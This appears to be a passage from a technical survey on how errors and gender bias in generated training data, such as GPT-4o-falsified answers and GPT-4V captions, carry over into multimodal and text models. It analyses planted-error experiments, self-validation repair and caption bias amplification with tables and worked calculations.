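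In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), by contrast, data from a weaker generator worked best. The paper aims to make a model more cautious by training it on questions about threatening images. Four proprietary models each produced 360 question-answer pairs, and the same student was trained separately on each set. Harmful requests written inside an image succeeded 35.6% of the time before training, 22.8% after training on data from GPT-5, and 12.0% after training on data from the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Data from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro also gave worse results than GPT-4o-mini's. Each generator wrote the image prompts too, so the students saw different pictures. The paper attributes GPT-4o-mini's result to its shorter, more concrete prompts. Because the test measures caution rather than ability, a focused style may matter more than a strong generator.

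Newer training methods can separate a teacher's knowledge from its style. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher only scores each token. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) compares two sets of teachers, one slightly better than the other, and finds that most of the difference carries over to the student. In *Visual-OPSD* (2026), the student beat its teacher on six of nine benchmarks without adopting its long answers, and took 10 seconds per question, compared with the teacher's 143. The paper attributes the short answers to the student having no teacher-written text to copy. This method would avoid the problem in the RLHF-V test, where 1,200 GPT-4V descriptions passed on their length along with their content. But it requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which owners of proprietary models rarely provide.

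## Experiments that plant known errors in training data

When developers switch generators, the length and style of the answers change along with the number of errors, which makes the effect of the errors hard to separate. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing a chosen share of the answers in an existing dataset with wrong ones and changing nothing else. They then know which answers they falsified, whereas an audit of naturally occurring errors can only estimate which answers are wrong.

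### Wrong answers from GPT-4o

In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted known errors in the training data of multimodal models. They followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe but used newer language models, mainly LLaMA-3.1 with eight billion parameters. They trained the connector on about 600,000 captioned images, then tuned the model on 100,000 randomly chosen examples from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data.

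The researchers planted errors by giving GPT-4o an image with its questions and answers and telling it to make every answer wrong. The new answers had to look plausible to someone who couldn't see the image. In GPT-4o's answers, the words "British tennis" on a wall became "French tennis" and a lobster sandwich became a turkey sandwich. GPT-4o also swapped "yes" and "no", changed the letters of multiple-choice answers and moved bounding boxes.

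The team tested the models on 11 benchmarks and averaged the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 original examples | 61.7 |
| 40,000 original examples | 59.3 |
| 40,000 original examples and 60,000 with wrong answers | 39.1 |

Removing 60,000 examples lowered performance by 2.4 points, while giving them wrong answers lowered it by 22.6. At lower error rates, corrupting examples was also worse than removing them on most benchmarks.

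Gou and colleagues call the original data clean, but it includes LLaVA's GPT-4 text, in which HalluciDoctor found many false statements. The experiment therefore measures the harm from additional errors.

The damage was very uneven. The next table compares a model trained on the original data with one trained on data in which half the answers were wrong.

| Benchmark | Form of the answer | Original data | Half wrong |
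|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception (out of 2,000) | Yes or no | 1,480 | 668 |
| POPE | Yes or no | 84.3 | 62.9 |
| GQA | Word or phrase | 59.2 | 41.9 |
| OKVQA | Word or phrase | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| TextVQA | Word or phrase | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench | Free | 66.3 | 57.3 |
| MM-Vet | Free | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| MMBench | Multiple choice | 66.9 | 63.8 |
| SEED-Bench | Multiple choice | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| ScienceQA | Multiple choice | 75.5 | 74.0 |

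On MME, the corrupted model did no better than chance. Each of the ten perception subtasks gives up to 100 points for the share of questions answered correctly and up to 100 for the share of images with both questions answered correctly. Random guessing therefore earns about 50 and 25 points per subtask, or 750 in total. But the corrupted model lost only 1.5 points on ScienceQA.

### Why the kind of error matters

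A short calculation explains much of this pattern. For inputs like x, let e be the share of training answers that are wrong. Let p\*(y|x) be the distribution of the correct answers and q(y|x) the distribution of the wrong ones. The training data then follows the mixture

p(y|x) = (1 − e) p\*(y|x) + e q(y|x).

Training minimizes the average of −log m(y|x), where m(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the training answer. This average equals the entropy of p, the distribution of training answers, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far m is from p. Training can't change the entropy, and the divergence is zero only when m equals p. With enough data and capacity, the model therefore learns the whole mixture of answers, including the errors.

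This need not make its answers wrong, because a model usually gives the answer it considers most likely. If each question has one correct answer, that answer stays in first place as long as

1 − e > e · q_max, or equivalently e < 1 / (1 + q_max),

where q_max is the share of the most common wrong answer among all the wrong ones.

Suppose a question has ten possible answers and 40% of the training answers are wrong, spread evenly over the nine wrong options. The right answer has a probability of 0.60, and each wrong one has 0.40 / 9, or about 0.044. The model still answers correctly, and would until the error rate reached 90%.

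Now suppose that 5% of the images share a recognizable feature, such as a small figure in the background, and that 80% of the labels for these images give the same wrong answer. All other labels are correct. The model learns the wrong answer for these images because it is more common than the right one. Only 4% of all labels are wrong, a tenth of the rate in the first case, so a developer who compared the two datasets by overall error rate would choose the more harmful one.

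The second result depends on the model recognizing the feature. If the model can't distinguish images with the feature from the rest, it learns one answer distribution for all images, and the 4% of labels that are wrong have little effect.

The formula fits the scores in Gou and colleagues' experiment well. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so q_max is 1 and the limit is 50%. When half the answers are wrong, "yes" and "no" in the training data carry no information about the image. For a multiple-choice question with four options, if half the answers are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the right letter still appears 50% of the time and each wrong letter about 17%. Open questions should fall between these two cases, because the wrong answers GPT-4o substitutes are fairly predictable, such as lettuce for broccoli.

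At 60% corruption, most yes-or-no answers in the data are wrong, so the model should learn to give the wrong answer. This would help explain why the average score dropped from 49.1 at 50% corruption to 39.1 at 60%. The explanation is an inference from the scores, and training a model with only the yes-or-no answers corrupted could test it.

The calculation also assumes unlimited data. *TextTeacher* (2026) reports a case close to the first example, in which half the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, were replaced with random wrong ones. An image classifier trained on this data still reached 63.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a similar finding by Rolnick and colleagues that networks could learn the right answers even when wrong labels outnumbered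 correct ones, but needed more data to do so.

The model still learns evenly spread errors. In the first case, it will be wrong 40% of the time if it samples answers from its learned probabilities instead of always giving the most likely one.

### Evidence that the damage is reversible

A model that answers "yes" whenever the correct answer is "no" must be able to distinguish the two cases. Its low score would then reflect the answers it has learned to give rather than poor visual ability. Gou and colleagues argue more generally that the harm is superficial, meaning that the model keeps the ability to answer correctly and the effect can be undone. They offer three kinds of evidence.

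When researchers corrupted only some tasks, leaving 60% of the training data wrong but the short-answer questions clean, the model scored about as well on short-answer benchmarks as one trained entirely on original data. The same was true for multiple-choice questions and for conversations.

However, the training questions contain fixed phrases such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", so the model can recognize the task and learn to answer wrongly for one format and correctly for another, much as it can with images that share a feature in the second case above. This confines the damage to one format, but a developer whose conversation data is full of errors may then see nothing unusual on a multiple-choice benchmark.

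Gou and colleagues then looked for the weights responsible for the wrong answers:

1. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss and took the absolute value, which roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
2. They averaged this score over 1,000 corrupted examples for the corrupted model, and over 1,000 clean examples for a model trained on clean data.
3. They selected the top 20% of weights for the corrupted examples and discarded any that were also in the top 22% for the clean ones.
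4. They set the remaining weights, 1.39% of the total, to zero in the corrupted model.

This raised the average score from 39.1 to 57.1, close to the 59.3 from training on 40,000 clean examples. Selecting fewer weights raised the score less, to 51.4 with 0.84% of the weights and 55.2 with 1.16%.

This is the strongest of the three results because setting weights to zero gives the model no new examples to learn from, so most of the ability to answer correctly must already have been in the network. The method has little practical value for repair so far, since it requires a model trained on clean data for comparison. The team also enlarged the selection until performance clearly improved, so the best figure is somewhat optimistic.

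For the third test, the researchers continued training the corrupted models on clean examples. All of them improved with 20,000 examples, and with more they quickly approached the clean model's score. Training a new model on the same selected examples consistently gave worse results than continuing from the corrupted one, so the corrupted training had also taught something useful. The speed of the recovery fits the Vision-Flan runs, in which 1,000 examples at the end of training were enough to change how a model answered.

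### Letting the corrupted model judge its own data

Further training requires clean examples, which a developer with a flawed dataset may not have. Gou and colleagues found that the corrupted model could often identify clean examples itself. In a method they call self-validation, they showed the model each training image, question and answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They then continued training on the examples the model rated most likely to be correct.

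They tested this on 100,000 examples, half of them wrong. With a cut-off that kept a quarter of the clean examples (12,500), fewer than 1,400 wrong ones were also selected, so more than 90% of the selection was clean. When they selected by perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model, and kept the same number of clean examples, less than 70% of the selection was clean. Perplexity is a weaker signal here because training on wrong answers lowers their perplexity, and because GPT-4o wrote them to look plausible without the image.

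Surprisingly, models trained on some wrong answers were better judges than the model trained on clean data. The researchers explain this with Bayes' theorem. If a share c of all answers is wrong, the probability that answer y is correct is

P(correct | x, y) = 1 − c · p(y | x, wrong) / p(y | x),

where p(y | x, wrong) is the probability of y among wrong answers to the question, and p(y | x) is its probability among all answers. To estimate the first, they asked the model for an incorrect answer, and for the second they asked the question normally.

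With invented numbers, let c be 0.5. If a planted answer has a probability of 0.3 among wrong answers and 0.2 overall, the probability that it is correct is 1 − 0.5 × (0.3/0.2), or 0.25. If the true answer has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4, the result is 0.975. When the team planted errors in 10% of the training data, the model's estimate of a planted answer's probability among wrong answers rose sharply, while its estimate of the overall probability rose only slightly. This made wrong answers easier to recognize. With more errors, the ratio of the first estimate to the second gradually fell but stayed above 1, and the advantage shrank.

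The table shows average scores after training on half-wrong data and after each kind of repair.

| Language model | Original data | Half wrong | Repaired with perplexity | Repaired with self-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 45.8 | 36.0 | 39.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 55.8 | 43.7 | 46.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 59.8 | 45.6 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 61.7 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 60.2 |

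The errors cost all four models between 20% and 24% of their original scores, so larger size gave no protection. Self-validation recovered between 88% and 99% of this loss in the three larger models, but only 64% in the smallest. The smallest model judged its data poorly, and only examples known to be clean restored its performance. Gou and colleagues conclude that self-validation is an ability that appears only in larger models.

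Established methods for noisy data did worse. Three of them train only on examples with a small loss, on the theory that wrong labels are harder to fit. For the LLaMA model, all three scored lower than ordinary training on the corrupted data.

One reason for caution is that GPT-4o wrote all the planted answers from the same prompt, whereas the correct answers came from people, templates and earlier models. The judge may partly have learned to recognize how GPT-4o falsifies an answer. In ordinary generated data, the same model writes both the true and the false statements, often in one sentence.

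### Noise in text-only fine-tuning

Experiments on text suggest that errors in the answers matter much more than errors in the questions. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests three language models on three tasks. In some runs, the researchers planted wrong answers: reversed sentiment labels for reviews, random answers from other questions, and unrelated French sentences in place of translations. In separate runs, they left the answers unchanged and put typing or grammar mistakes into the input.

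| Task and measure | Model | Clean data | 40% wrong answers | 40% typing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| | Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| | Llama 2, 7 billion | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Question answering (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| | Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| | Llama 2, 7 billion | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
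| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| | Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| | Llama 2, 7 billion | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

The mixture formula explains the contrast between sentiment and translation. A review has only one wrong label, so 40% errors leave the right one a narrow lead of 0.6 to 0.4, which limited training can easily reverse. The wrong translations were unrelated French sentences, so no single one gains much probability, and the two newer models lost only about two points. Question answering fits this explanation less well, because its wrong answers were also random, yet Qwen2 lost 18 points.

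Accuracy also depended on which labels were reversed. When the researchers reversed 40% of GPT-2's training labels, accuracy fell to 82.3% if they chose the examples at random and to 75.5% if they chose them for their influence on the model.

The most useful result is that scores can vary widely between runs of the same experiment. The researchers repeated the sentiment run for Llama 2 with 40% wrong labels, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the data. Accuracy was 95.7% with one seed, 83.5% with another and 27.2% with a third. The corresponding runs on clean data all scored 94.0% or 94.5%. A single run near the 50% limit could therefore suggest anything from no effect to complete collapse. Gou and colleagues report one score for each setting, but the drop appears in all four of their models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences of a few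 points on one benchmark are less trustworthy.

Errors in the input may even help. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) describes training runs in which 25% to 100% of the instructions were altered, for example by deleting words, and suggests that this may make a model more robust to carelessly worded requests. The correct answer remains the target, so the model learns to give it despite the flawed wording.

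Errors in longer answers differ in how far they spread. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer of language models trained on flawed step-by-step solutions. The models tolerated many isolated errors, such as a single miscalculation, but even a few logical errors that spoiled all later steps did harm. The same might be true of generated image descriptions, where a wrong colour affects one phrase but mistaking a wedding for a funeral affects most of the text.

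### Subtle defects in multimodal data

GPT-4o's replacements in Gou and colleagues' experiment often made the entire answer wrong. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evian*, planted less conspicuous errors. They took 300,000 examples from eight multimodal datasets, left 50,000 unchanged and had a large Qwen3 language model insert a defect into each of the others. It worked from the text alone. There were three groups of defects:

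- **Mismatches with the image**, such as a wrong colour or position, or a plausible object that isn't there.
- **Faulty reasoning**, such as concluding from one running person that a marathon team is training.
- **False knowledge**, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in London.

The procedure favoured false knowledge and faulty reasoning wherever the original text contained knowledge or reasoning to distort. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a two-billion-parameter multimodal model, on the data with and without the defects.

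| Benchmark | Unaltered data | With defects in 250,000 of 300,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MME (points) | 1,715 | 1,553 |
| MMBench | 67.3 | 59.5 |
| SEED-Bench | 64.2 | 57.4 |
| ScienceQA | 72.9 | 62.7 |
| A-OKVQA | 75.1 | 69.3 |
| POPE | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Average | 70.1 | 63.8 |

Defects in 83% of the examples lowered the average by only 6.3 points, most likely because each defect changed only a detail of the response, so most of the training signal was still correct. Some defects may also have been true by accident, because the language model could not check them against the image. Finally, the model was trained for a single pass over the data at a low learning rate, which limits how much any dataset can change a model.

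In Jia and colleagues' experiment, ScienceQA scores fell by ten points and POPE scores hardly changed. This is nearly the reverse of Gou and colleagues' result, in which POPE scores collapsed and ScienceQA scores held up. The difference is probably due to the choice of planted errors. Gou and colleagues' prompt reversed yes-or-no answers, which POPE and MME depend on, while Jia and colleagues' procedure favoured errors of reasoning and knowledge, which ScienceQA tests. Neither experiment can therefore show which abilities are generally most vulnerable to bad data.

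Adding more corrupted data barely raised the average score, from 63.2 with a random 10,000 examples to 63.8 with all 300,000. When the team rated each response for logic, factual accuracy and consistency with the image, then trained on the 10,000 rated highest, the average rose to 70.2, about the same as with all the unaltered data.

The paper also presents 70.2 as the result of selecting 10,000 examples from the unaltered data, which would be a test on natural errors. But all six benchmark scores are identical to those from the corrupted pool, so the two rows appear to describe the same model. The comparison therefore provides no separate evidence about natural errors.

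### How well planted errors stand in for natural ones

Planted errors help isolate a cause, but they are probably easier to resist and remove than natural ones. Gou and colleagues spread theirs evenly over the training examples in their main runs, whereas generators make more mistakes on some images than on others and tend to repeat them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns, for instance, that a language model may consistently misclassify certain topics. A bias that a student model inherits from its teacher is also an error of this kind.

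According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, a 2022 study of text classification by Zhu and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, withstood artificial label errors but did much worse with realistic ones that depended on the text.

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) studied natural errors in more detail in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*. Large open models marked the names in a text and their types, such as person or place, and smaller models learned from these labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of names found with the share of marked names that are correct.

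| Dataset | Small model trained on correct labels | Small model trained on the large model's labels | Large model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The small models scored within about three points of the model that labelled their data, and far below their own scores with correct labels. Random, thinly spread errors should have averaged out in training, but these errors did not.

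The small model's mistakes also tended to occur where the large model had made mistakes. This was true of about 79% of the names it missed and 81% of those it marked with the wrong boundaries, but only 55% of those it assigned the wrong type. Some names are hard for any model, so part of this overlap would exist even if the small model had inherited no errors. A comparison with the errors of a model trained on correct labels would show how much.

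Removing natural errors automatically was harder too. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used the correct labels to exclude every wrong one, they nearly matched training on clean data. Without the correct labels, they had to rely on the model's confidence to find errors. Their best methods for DistilBERT, one of the small models, gained 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, or 5% to 12% of the gap to clean training. Using perplexity, the closest equivalent in their experiment, Gou and colleagues recovered 26% to 64% of the loss from planted errors. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results are consistent with natural errors being harder to detect.

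Self-validation may also work less well on natural errors, because the explanation for its success assumes that every question is equally likely to have a wrong answer. In the second case above, 4% of all labels are wrong, but 80% of the labels for images with the shared feature are. For such an image, the wrong answer has a probability of 1 among wrong answers and 0.8 among all answers. A judge that used the average error rate would calculate a 95% probability that the wrong answer is correct (1 − 0.04 × 1 / 0.8). With the true error rate for these images, 0.8, that probability would be zero. But the model cannot infer the true rate if nearly all its evidence about such images is wrong.

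*SIMIT* (2026) proposes a measure of this risk: the share of wrong labels on questions the model gets wrong, minus the share on questions it already answers correctly. Suppose a model fails on a quarter of all questions and 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are evenly spread, the difference is zero. If they affect 65% of the labels on the questions the model fails and 5% of the others, the overall rate is still 20%, but the difference is 60 percentage points. Training would then reinforce many of the model's existing mistakes. Errors in generated image data could easily be concentrated in this way, since both the generator and the student may misread small print or crowded backgrounds.

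The multimodal experiments have not tested this directly. Gou and colleagues came closest by corrupting only some task formats, but a format is much easier to recognize than a type of image. They also did not test language models with more than eight billion parameters. A larger model may be better at judging its data, as the Qwen results suggest, but it may also be better at recognizing the kinds of image that are consistently mislabeled, and so learn those errors more readily.

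## Gender bias in generated captions and in models trained on them

Experiments with planted errors leave out the systematic errors that generators make on their own. For example, a generator may label most people in kitchens as women and most people on skateboards as men, regardless of their actual gender, and a student trained on its captions can learn the same bias. Gender bias is the easiest of these biases to measure because captions mention gender more often than race or age.

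In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) compared human captions of COCO photographs with three sets of generated captions, and then trained the same captioning model separately on each set. This helps to separate bias in the data from bias that training adds.

### Three measures of gender bias in captions

Each measure requires photographs labelled as showing a woman or a man.

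- Gender error is the share of captions that call a woman a man or a man a woman.
- Recall disparity compares how often captions mention the objects around men and around women. If captions mention 60% of the handbags in photographs of women and 40% of those in photographs of men, the difference for handbags is 20 percentage points. Recall disparity is the average difference over COCO's 80 object categories, regardless of which gender has the higher figure.
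- LIC measures how well a classifier can guess the person's gender from a caption with words such as "woman" and "boy" masked, compared with how well it can do so from human captions.

To compute LIC, researchers score each correct guess by the classifier's confidence and each wrong guess as zero. Suppose the classifier guesses correctly for three of four generated captions, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its average score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0) / 4 = 0.60. If a classifier trained on human captions averages 0.45, LIC is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, or 15 on the scale Hirota and colleagues use.

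A high LIC can come from accurate details as well as from stereotypes. If a woman is wearing a dress and a long caption mentions it, the classifier can predict her gender from that detail. The score rises in the same way if the generator invents the dress because the person is a woman.

Recall disparity has a different weakness. It ignores the direction of each difference, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. If captions mention an object half the time for both genders, but only ten photographs of each gender contain it, chance alone produces an expected difference of about 18 percentage points.

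### Human captions and three generated sets

All three generated sets are based on COCO's training photographs. ShareGPT4V consists of long descriptions by GPT-4V or by the captioning model trained on GPT-4V's output. For FuseCap and CapsFusion, ChatGPT works from text alone, merging the original caption with text produced by vision models. In FuseCap, several vision models extract details such as objects, while in CapsFusion, the captioning model BLIP describes the image.

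In the table, length is in tokens, and object recall is the share of an image's objects that its caption mentions. The last two columns are the per-caption and per-object versions of CHAIR. All figures except length and LIC are percentages or percentage points.

| Captions | Length | Object recall | Gender error | LIC | Recall disparity | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among those mentioned |
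|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (COCO) | 11.3 | 42.6 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4 | 3.2 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7 | 2.5 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 20.7 | 5.7 |

In the first row, LIC is zero by definition for human captions, and the other zeros suggest that the human captions helped determine which genders and objects counted as correct. The zeros therefore don't show that people made no mistakes.

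All three generated sets scored worse than the human captions on every measure of bias and hallucination. Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions are more biased, citing the correlation between object recall and LIC (R² = 0.99). But the correlation rests on only four points, and one of them is zero by definition. Some correlation would also arise without any stereotyping, because captions that mention more of a picture give the classifier more information.

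Comparing FuseCap with ShareGPT4V also suggests that bias and hallucination do not simply increase with descriptiveness. Their captions mention almost the same share of the objects present, but FuseCap has less than half of ShareGPT4V's recall disparity and less than half its share of captions that mention an absent object. FuseCap's captions are only a quarter as long.

The published examples show several different problems:

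- An annotator wrote of "a snowboarder in shorts and a t-shirt" without giving a gender. ShareGPT4V has a "young man" doing a skateboard trick, and the researchers class this as a gender error.
- For a photograph of a woman eating dinner, FuseCap adds a smiling man in black glasses who isn't there.
- For a boy eating at a counter, CapsFusion adds a little girl with a sandwich.

The last two are mainly hallucinations, but they may also raise the gender error if a caption counts as wrong whenever it mentions the other gender.

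Some disparities don't follow a stereotype. Human captions mention handbags about equally often for men and women, while ShareGPT4V captions mention them much more often in photographs of men. The generator may treat a man's handbag as more noteworthy. A model trained on these captions would learn to mention the same object more or less often depending on whether it appears with a man or a woman.

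Hirota and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the language models that write or merge the captions, and that it stays in the data because no person checks the result. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

### What the captioning models learned

The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained BLIP model for five epochs on each set of captions and used each fine-tuned model to caption COCO's validation photographs. The table gives the scores, with the change from the training captions' scores in parentheses.

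| Training captions | Gender error | LIC | Recall disparity | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (COCO) | 3.1 (+3.1) | 5.5 (+5.5) | 7.8 (+0.8) | 4.7 (+4.7) | 3.1 (+3.1) |
| CapsFusion | 4.2 (+2.8) | 6.3 (+5.1) | 8.8 (+1.2) | 7.2 (+3.7) | 4.4 (+2.2) |
| FuseCap | 4.8 (+1.6) | 17.3 (+3.0) | 16.3 (+6.4) | 13.2 (+4.0) | 6.3 (+2.3) |
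| ShareGPT4V | 3.4 (+0.9) | 14.3 (−3.1) | 30.5 (+5.6) | 21.5 (+0.8) | 6.9 (+1.2) |

These results are good evidence that the models inherited errors and biases from their training captions. The four models started from the same weights and trained on the same photographs, and they differ in roughly the same way as their training captions. The model trained on ShareGPT4V has nearly four times the recall disparity of the one trained on human captions, and it mentions absent objects in more than four times as many captions. Part of this difference comes from length, since the captions it generates average 154 tokens and the other model's average 11.

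Gender error is a partial exception. It ranges only from 3.1% to 4.8%, and Hirota and colleagues give a single score for each model, so the differences could be due to chance.

### The claim that training amplified the bias

Hirota and colleagues report in their abstract that training on the generated captions amplified gender bias by 30.9% and hallucination by 59.5% on average. The hallucination figure matches the mean relative increase in the share of absent objects, shown in the last column of the table. That share rose by 21% for ShareGPT4V (from 5.7 to 6.9), 57.5% for FuseCap (from 4.0 to 6.3) and 100% for CapsFusion (from 2.2 to 4.4).

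More than half of that average comes from CapsFusion, which has the fewest hallucinations of the three. Its rate doubled, but the increase was only 2.2 percentage points. For ShareGPT4V, the share of captions that mention an absent object rose by 0.8 points, a relative increase of 4%.

The figure for gender bias is harder to reproduce. The average relative rise is 34% for recall disparity, 95% for gender error and 143% for LIC. The LIC average is so high because CapsFusion's LIC started at only 1.2. LIC fell by 18% for ShareGPT4V, the most biased dataset, so training reduced its bias on that measure.

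The more important comparison is with the model trained on human captions. Its gender error, LIC and hallucination rates all rose from zero, and by more than those of any model trained on generated captions. The study scores its training captions as having no errors, so these rises must come largely from BLIP's own mistakes on new photographs, and the other three models make such mistakes too.

A rough calculation shows how much this explains. Suppose that every model adds an absent object to 4.7% of its captions, independently of the errors it learned from the data. The expected rate for ShareGPT4V is then 1 − (1 − 0.207)(1 − 0.047), or 24.4%, and the measured rate is slightly lower, at 21.5%. The expected rates for FuseCap and CapsFusion are 13.5% and 8.0%, and the measured rates are again slightly lower, at 13.2% and 7.2%. For gender error, the expected rates are 5.5%, 6.2% and 4.5%, in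 the same order, and the measured rates are 3.4%, 4.8% and 4.2%.

The rises in hallucination and gender error can therefore be explained without amplification, because inherited errors plus the ordinary mistakes of a captioning model would produce rises at least as large.

Recall disparity, however, rose by 5.6 points for ShareGPT4V and 6.4 for FuseCap, compared with 0.8 for human captions, so BLIP's general weakness doesn't seem to explain the increase. Some of it could be due to chance, because the validation set is smaller than the training set and has fewer examples of rare objects, but this should also have affected the model trained on human captions. This is the study's best evidence of amplification, although confirming it would require repeated training runs.

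### How choosing the likeliest word amplifies a bias

A model can amplify gender bias even when it learns its training data perfectly. Suppose many training photographs show a person in a kitchen from behind, and 70% of their captions use the word "woman" and 30% use "man". If nothing in the picture indicates the person's gender, a well-trained model gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it always outputs the most likely word, it will output "woman" every time.

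The next table shows the percentage of captions that contain the word "woman". It adds a similar set of photographs from workshops, where the figure is 20%. Both sets are invented and equal in size.

| Photographs | Training captions | Model that samples words by probability | Model that always picks the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Workshop | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Both together | 45 | 45 | 50 |

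The gap in the share of women between kitchens and workshops doubles from 50 to 100 points, yet the overall share of women hardly changes. Someone who counted only how often "woman" appears in the model's captions would conclude that the model had added almost no bias.

Many systems sample words but favour likely ones, and the temperature setting controls how strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the probability of "woman" in the kitchen photographs rises from 70% to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%.

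Sampling in proportion to the learned probabilities would preserve the balance of the data but cause more errors. If 70% of the people in the kitchen photographs are women, always choosing the most likely word, "woman", gives the wrong answer for the 30% who are men. Choosing "woman" at random 70% of the time and "man" otherwise gives the wrong answer in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of cases. A developer who selects models by accuracy alone will therefore prefer the one that amplifies the bias.

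Picking the most likely word can also hide a bias. If the captions use "person" 40% of the time, "man" 35% and "woman" 25%, the model always outputs "person". Its probabilities still favor "man" over "woman", and this bias can appear when a question rules out "person".

### Guesses about people whose gender is hidden

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) found this pattern in four open multimodal models from 2024 and 2025. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with their faces hidden or turned away. A human annotator discarded any picture that revealed the person's gender.

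When the researchers asked what the person was doing, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned a gender. LLaVA-1.6 sometimes did, and nearly always chose male, as it did for 80% of delivery drivers. The researchers then asked all four models to guess "male" or "female" in one word.

| Occupation | Women among US workers, % | Guesses of "male" across the four models, % |
|---|---|---|
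| Firefighter | 5 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49 | 88–98 |
| Florist | 66 | 82–88 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33–58 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88–97 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72–97 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12–40 |

The answers for firefighters fit the kitchen example, since the models turned a 95% majority into 100%, but the answers for hairdressers don't. If the models only exaggerated the gender balance of each occupation, they would call nearly all hairdressers women. They seem to have a general bias towards "male" that only a few occupations overcome. Qwen2-VL guessed "male" for one florist even though it wrote in its explanation that flower shops are typically associated with women.

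Instruction data is unlikely to be the original source of this preference. Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured how closely Qwen2-VL's internal representation of an image matched words for men and for women. Associations with women were strongest in the middle of the network and weakened towards the output. The base model, before instruction tuning, had the same pattern, but weaker. This suggests that pretraining created the preference and that later training strengthened it, though the comparison covers only one model.

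The test pictures are a possible weakness, because Gemini may have drawn figures with male-looking builds that the annotator didn't notice. The researchers got similar results with real photographs, but they tested only construction workers and nurses this way, not hairdressers or florists, whose results are the most surprising. The study also can't show what generated training data contributed, because the four models differ in much more than their data.

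### Generated captions that narrowed a gender gap

Hirota and colleagues used as their baseline captions that people had written for research. Most image-text data comes from the web, where the text is often much worse. Replacing that text with generated captions can reduce a bias.

*Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) trained CLIP models, the kind of encoder LLaVA uses, on web images. One model learned from the original web text and another from captions by BLIP-2. A third used web text where it matched the image well and BLIP-2 captions for many of the remaining images. The paper then tested the models on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by gender and by seven racial groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the racial groups.

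| Training text | Men | Women | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 89.0 | 41.0 | 65.0 |
| BLIP-2 captions | 75.4 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Both | 77.6 | 64.0 | 70.8 |

BLIP-2's captions reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 48 points to 12 by raising accuracy for women by 22 points and lowering it for men by 14.

The scores appear to be for choosing between "male" and "female". If so, the model trained on web text would label about 74% of an equal mix of men and women as male, and the model trained on BLIP-2 captions would label about 56% as male. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because the model trained on captions chooses "male" less often. The four-point rise in the mean score suggests that the ability to tell men and women apart improved much less.

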